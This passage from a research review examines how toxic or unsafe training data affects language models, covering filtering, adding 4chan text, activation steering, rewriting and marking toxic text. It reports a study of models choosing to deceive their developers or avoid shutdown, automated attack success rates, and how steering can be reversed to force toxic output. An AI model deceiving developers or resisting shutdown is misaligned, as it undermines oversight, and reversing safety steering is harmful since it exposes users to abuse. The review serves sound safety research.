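Dropping harmless sentences was an important control because a filter could reduce bias merely by making a model worse. Among the models that the researchers examined, those with a better grasp of language also tended to be more biased. The control shows that weaker language ability was not the main reason bias fell here.

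This is good evidence that toxic text contributes to stereotypes in a small model, but the size of the effect is less clear because the paper shows it only as curves on a chart. The researchers repeated a separate experiment on gender balance with four random starting points but do not describe doing so for toxicity. Their test also measures which sentence a model prefers, and a model might prefer a stereotyped sentence without ever writing one in a reply.

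### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues proposed adding toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They argued that a model trained on toxic text is easier to steer away from producing it later. To test this, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on C4 and on mixtures of C4 with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained the model twice on each mixture.

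Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

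entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each with a length of 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

The researchers first studied entanglement in a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable. For N patterns in M dimensions, average entanglement cannot be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 in this case. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on carefully cleaned text might have a poorly separated direction for toxicity.

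Entanglement can cause side effects in activation steering, which changes a model's output without retraining it by shifting some of its activations as it writes. Suppose a program shifts the activations 4 units away from the toxicity direction, and the direction for immigration overlaps with the toxicity direction by 0.8. The activations then also move 3.2 units along the immigration direction, which could make the model worse at writing about immigration. With an overlap of 0.2, they would move only 0.8 units along it.

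Li and colleagues looked for a clearer toxicity direction in Olmo by training probes, simple classifiers that use only a model's activations to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text in its training data than in the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model.

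They then steered the models by shifting the activations in 30 of each model's attention heads by a weak, medium or strong amount. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, the set of statements about minority groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows Perspective's scores for the continuations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
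|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic on both tests, which supports filtering. With steering, it became the less toxic model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score to 16.3, but lowered the clean model's score only to 36.3.

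The last column shows how steering worsened predictions of ordinary web text, measured by loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a typical probability of 7.4%. Weak steering of the 4chan model lowered this probability only slightly, to 7.1%, but strong steering lowered it to 4.0%.

The same steering strength raised the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare the two at a similar loss. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the two were about equal on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 and 13.3). Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If the steering used the same probes, that may explain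 why toxic training data helped more on ToxiGen.

When toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues say other developers would have to find the best share of toxic text for themselves.

The benefit also appeared with ordinary post-training. After direct preference optimization, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model (lower is better). This may be the most useful result for developers, since they use preference training far more than steering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on example conversations instead, the 4chan model was less than three points better on either test.

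The researchers also tested whether an automated attack could find prompts that made the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These results do not show that developers should stop filtering. Apertus was trained on about 750 times as much text as these models, and a larger model might form a clear toxicity direction from the little toxic text that a filter misses. All the added text came from 4chan, which has its own slang and favourite targets. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, and no comparison model was given the same amount of extra clean text. Perspective was the only measure of toxicity, and it tends to miss politely worded prejudice.

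The experiment also tested adding toxic text to a filtered corpus, which is different from leaving a corpus unfiltered. Toxic documents made up only about 2% of OpenWebText, so a developer who just switched off the filter would probably fall well short of the 10% that worked best. The benefit also depends on later training or steering, so anyone who runs an open model without its steering would get the more toxic version.

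### Unsafe examples in later training

Developers use far fewer examples in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so each one affects the model more. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models of one to eight billion parameters on 10,000 harmless conversations, then repeated the training with 66 to 97 unsafe examples added. In one unsafe example, a user asks how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the assistant explains how.

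GPT-4o rated the models' answers for harm. The share that got the worst rating rose for all three models on all three tests, by between 4 and 24 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on the ToxicChat test, it rose from 32.0% to 40.7%. Less than 1% of the training data was therefore enough to make a model noticeably less safe.

The researchers also tried to repair the damage by removing the 30 examples that a detector rated most harmful and training again. On ToxicChat, the best method lowered Llama's share to 22.7%, which is less than when the training data contained no unsafe examples. On another test, a different method raised the share from 60% to 74%. It is hard to see how the removals could have caused either result, so chance probably played a large part. Each test seems to have used only 10 to 30 prompts, with five answers to each.

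These unsafe examples cover many kinds of harmful request, and only some concern hate. The case for screening fine-tuning data is still fairly strong, because the increase appeared in every comparison and 10,000 conversations take little effort to check.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, put safety measures into pretraining itself. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using filtering together with several other methods:

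- A language model rewrote harmful pages to explain why they were harmful.
- It also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, and then into articles with a moral lesson.
- A special marker flagged harmful passages that stayed in the training data.

Attacks meant to make the model give harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures. The model did as well as before on standard tests of ability, but it refused some harmless requests.

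That is a large improvement, but it is evidence for the combined methods, and filtering alone may have contributed little. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's team and Li's team both found that filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team also tested Maini's models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist further harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

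### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering worked very well in an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but were otherwise as capable as before. They still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the excluded material, whereas safety measures added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

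O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering removes knowledge more durably than it removes tendencies. They suggest that knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot easily work it out. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. A model could pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text, and a short prompt or a little fine-tuning could bring them out.

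Hate speech seems to involve both knowledge and tendencies. The meaning of a coded term such as "skypes" is knowledge, and a model that has never seen the code cannot recognise or use it. Contempt for a group is closer to a tendency. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering could keep obscure slurs and codes out of a model but would do less to stop it from demeaning people in ordinary words. However, their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a user could supply a slur in the same way.

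Work on filtering knowledge raises a doubt about Li's argument. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still be trained to behave as intended on medical questions, even though the models knew little about medicine. If a model had to read about a subject before it could learn to handle it well, heavy filtering should have made this training harder. It is unclear whether the same applies to toxicity, where the desired behaviour may depend more on recognising the text to avoid.

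In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models with 6.9 billion parameters, acting as AI assistants, would choose to do things like deceive their developers or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before post-training. The researchers wrote training documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

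| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed this tendency, but adding good examples changed it far more, even though they made up only about 1% of the training text. The advantage lasted through post-training. For hate speech, adding text in which people answer prejudice well might similarly achieve more than deleting the prejudice. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and the model in their study only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than an open conversation about immigration.

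Another result from Tice and colleagues resembles Li's. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model did. They think the explanation may be the same, that later training can target a behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it. This is the best sign so far that Li's finding extends beyond 4chan posts and billion-parameter models, though the text is very different.

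The effect of filtering may also depend on the size of the training run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". That research concerned filters for low-quality text and how well models learn in general, so it does not show that models trained on unfiltered text are as polite as those trained on filtered text. It does weaken the assumption that removing poor text does a model no harm. A developer running out of new training text has a stronger reason to keep material such as angry forum threads.

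### Rewriting toxic text

A developer who wants to keep the information in a toxic page can have a language model rewrite the page. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages. The aim was to remove the abuse and keep any useful facts about the world.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a more elaborate method. They trained a small model on hate speech so that it would predict hateful words well. A larger model then rewrote each hateful text. Whenever the small model favoured a word much more than the larger one did, the program made that word less likely. The program produced several versions of each text and chose the one with the highest total:

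total = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

Toxicity is the Detoxify score, similarity measures how close the rewritten text is in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL, an older model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 18% of prompts, down from 42%.

The formula has a weakness when the meaning itself is hateful. Suppose the original is "[slur] are all thieves", λ is 0.5, and two candidates have the invented scores below.

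| Rewritten version | Toxicity | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People from that country tend to steal." | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "Some people steal." | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The program would choose the first version, which removes only the slur and keeps the prejudice. This might help explain why rewriting sentences did so little to reduce stereotypes in the BabyLM experiment, while deleting them clearly did reduce stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues offer another explanation, that the rewriting model introduced its own biases into the corpus.

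Maini's team avoided this problem by telling the rewriting model to explain why a text was harmful, but their method can damage good sources. One of their examples is a museum-style caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption records a racist crime without endorsing it. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent's first replies mention neither Duluth nor 1920.

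### Marking and penalising toxic text

Li and colleagues also tested two ways of marking toxic text, both from earlier research by Prabhumoye and colleagues. One adds a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" to each training text, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. As with control tokens, the developer then starts each prompt with the label for harmless text.

On ToxiGen, these methods lowered the toxicity score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, they barely helped, with scores of 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.2 for the ordinary model. Marking therefore seems promising but unreliable. Maini and colleagues instead used a program that, while the model writes, looks for continuations their marker is unlikely to follow, so the user does not have to supply a label.

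*IF-GUIDE* goes further and trains the model to avoid toxic text. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data raises the probability of a given output. The researchers gave every training token a score for how much it promoted toxic continuations, minus how much it promoted harmless ones. They selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. The model then trained with this loss, where p is the probability that it gives to each token:

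loss = −Σ ln p (other tokens) + Σ ln p (selected tokens)

The first sum is the usual loss, which trains the model to predict ordinary text. The second sum has the opposite sign, so the loss rises when the model gives a selected token a high probability.

For Pythia-1B, the share of openings with a toxic continuation fell to 6.5%, compared with 35.7% after filtering with a classifier. Implicit toxicity fell to 23.0%, compared with 41.0%. The model also predicted ordinary text less well, with a perplexity of 22.2 instead of 18.7. Applying the method to already pretrained models largely avoided this problem, raising perplexity by at most 0.5%. The researchers used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples and to score most of the results, so the figure for implicit toxicity is more trustworthy.

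Simply deleting influential text worked much less well. When the researchers removed up to 10% of the training examples with the highest influence on toxicity, toxicity fell by no more than 10%. Removing half of all examples reduced it by a third and made perplexity 21% worse. They suspect that a model can still learn toxic language from the remaining text, which would limit any filter that only deletes.

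One of the researchers' own tests casts doubt on their claim that their models avoid "toxic concepts entirely". They looked for a toxicity direction in the trained model's activations and shifted the activations along it. Shifting them one way had no effect, but shifting them the other way made the model produce toxic text for every opening it was given. The model had apparently learned which text to avoid, and someone with access to its activations could reverse this avoidance. This fits Li's view that a model needs some representation of toxic language to avoid it.
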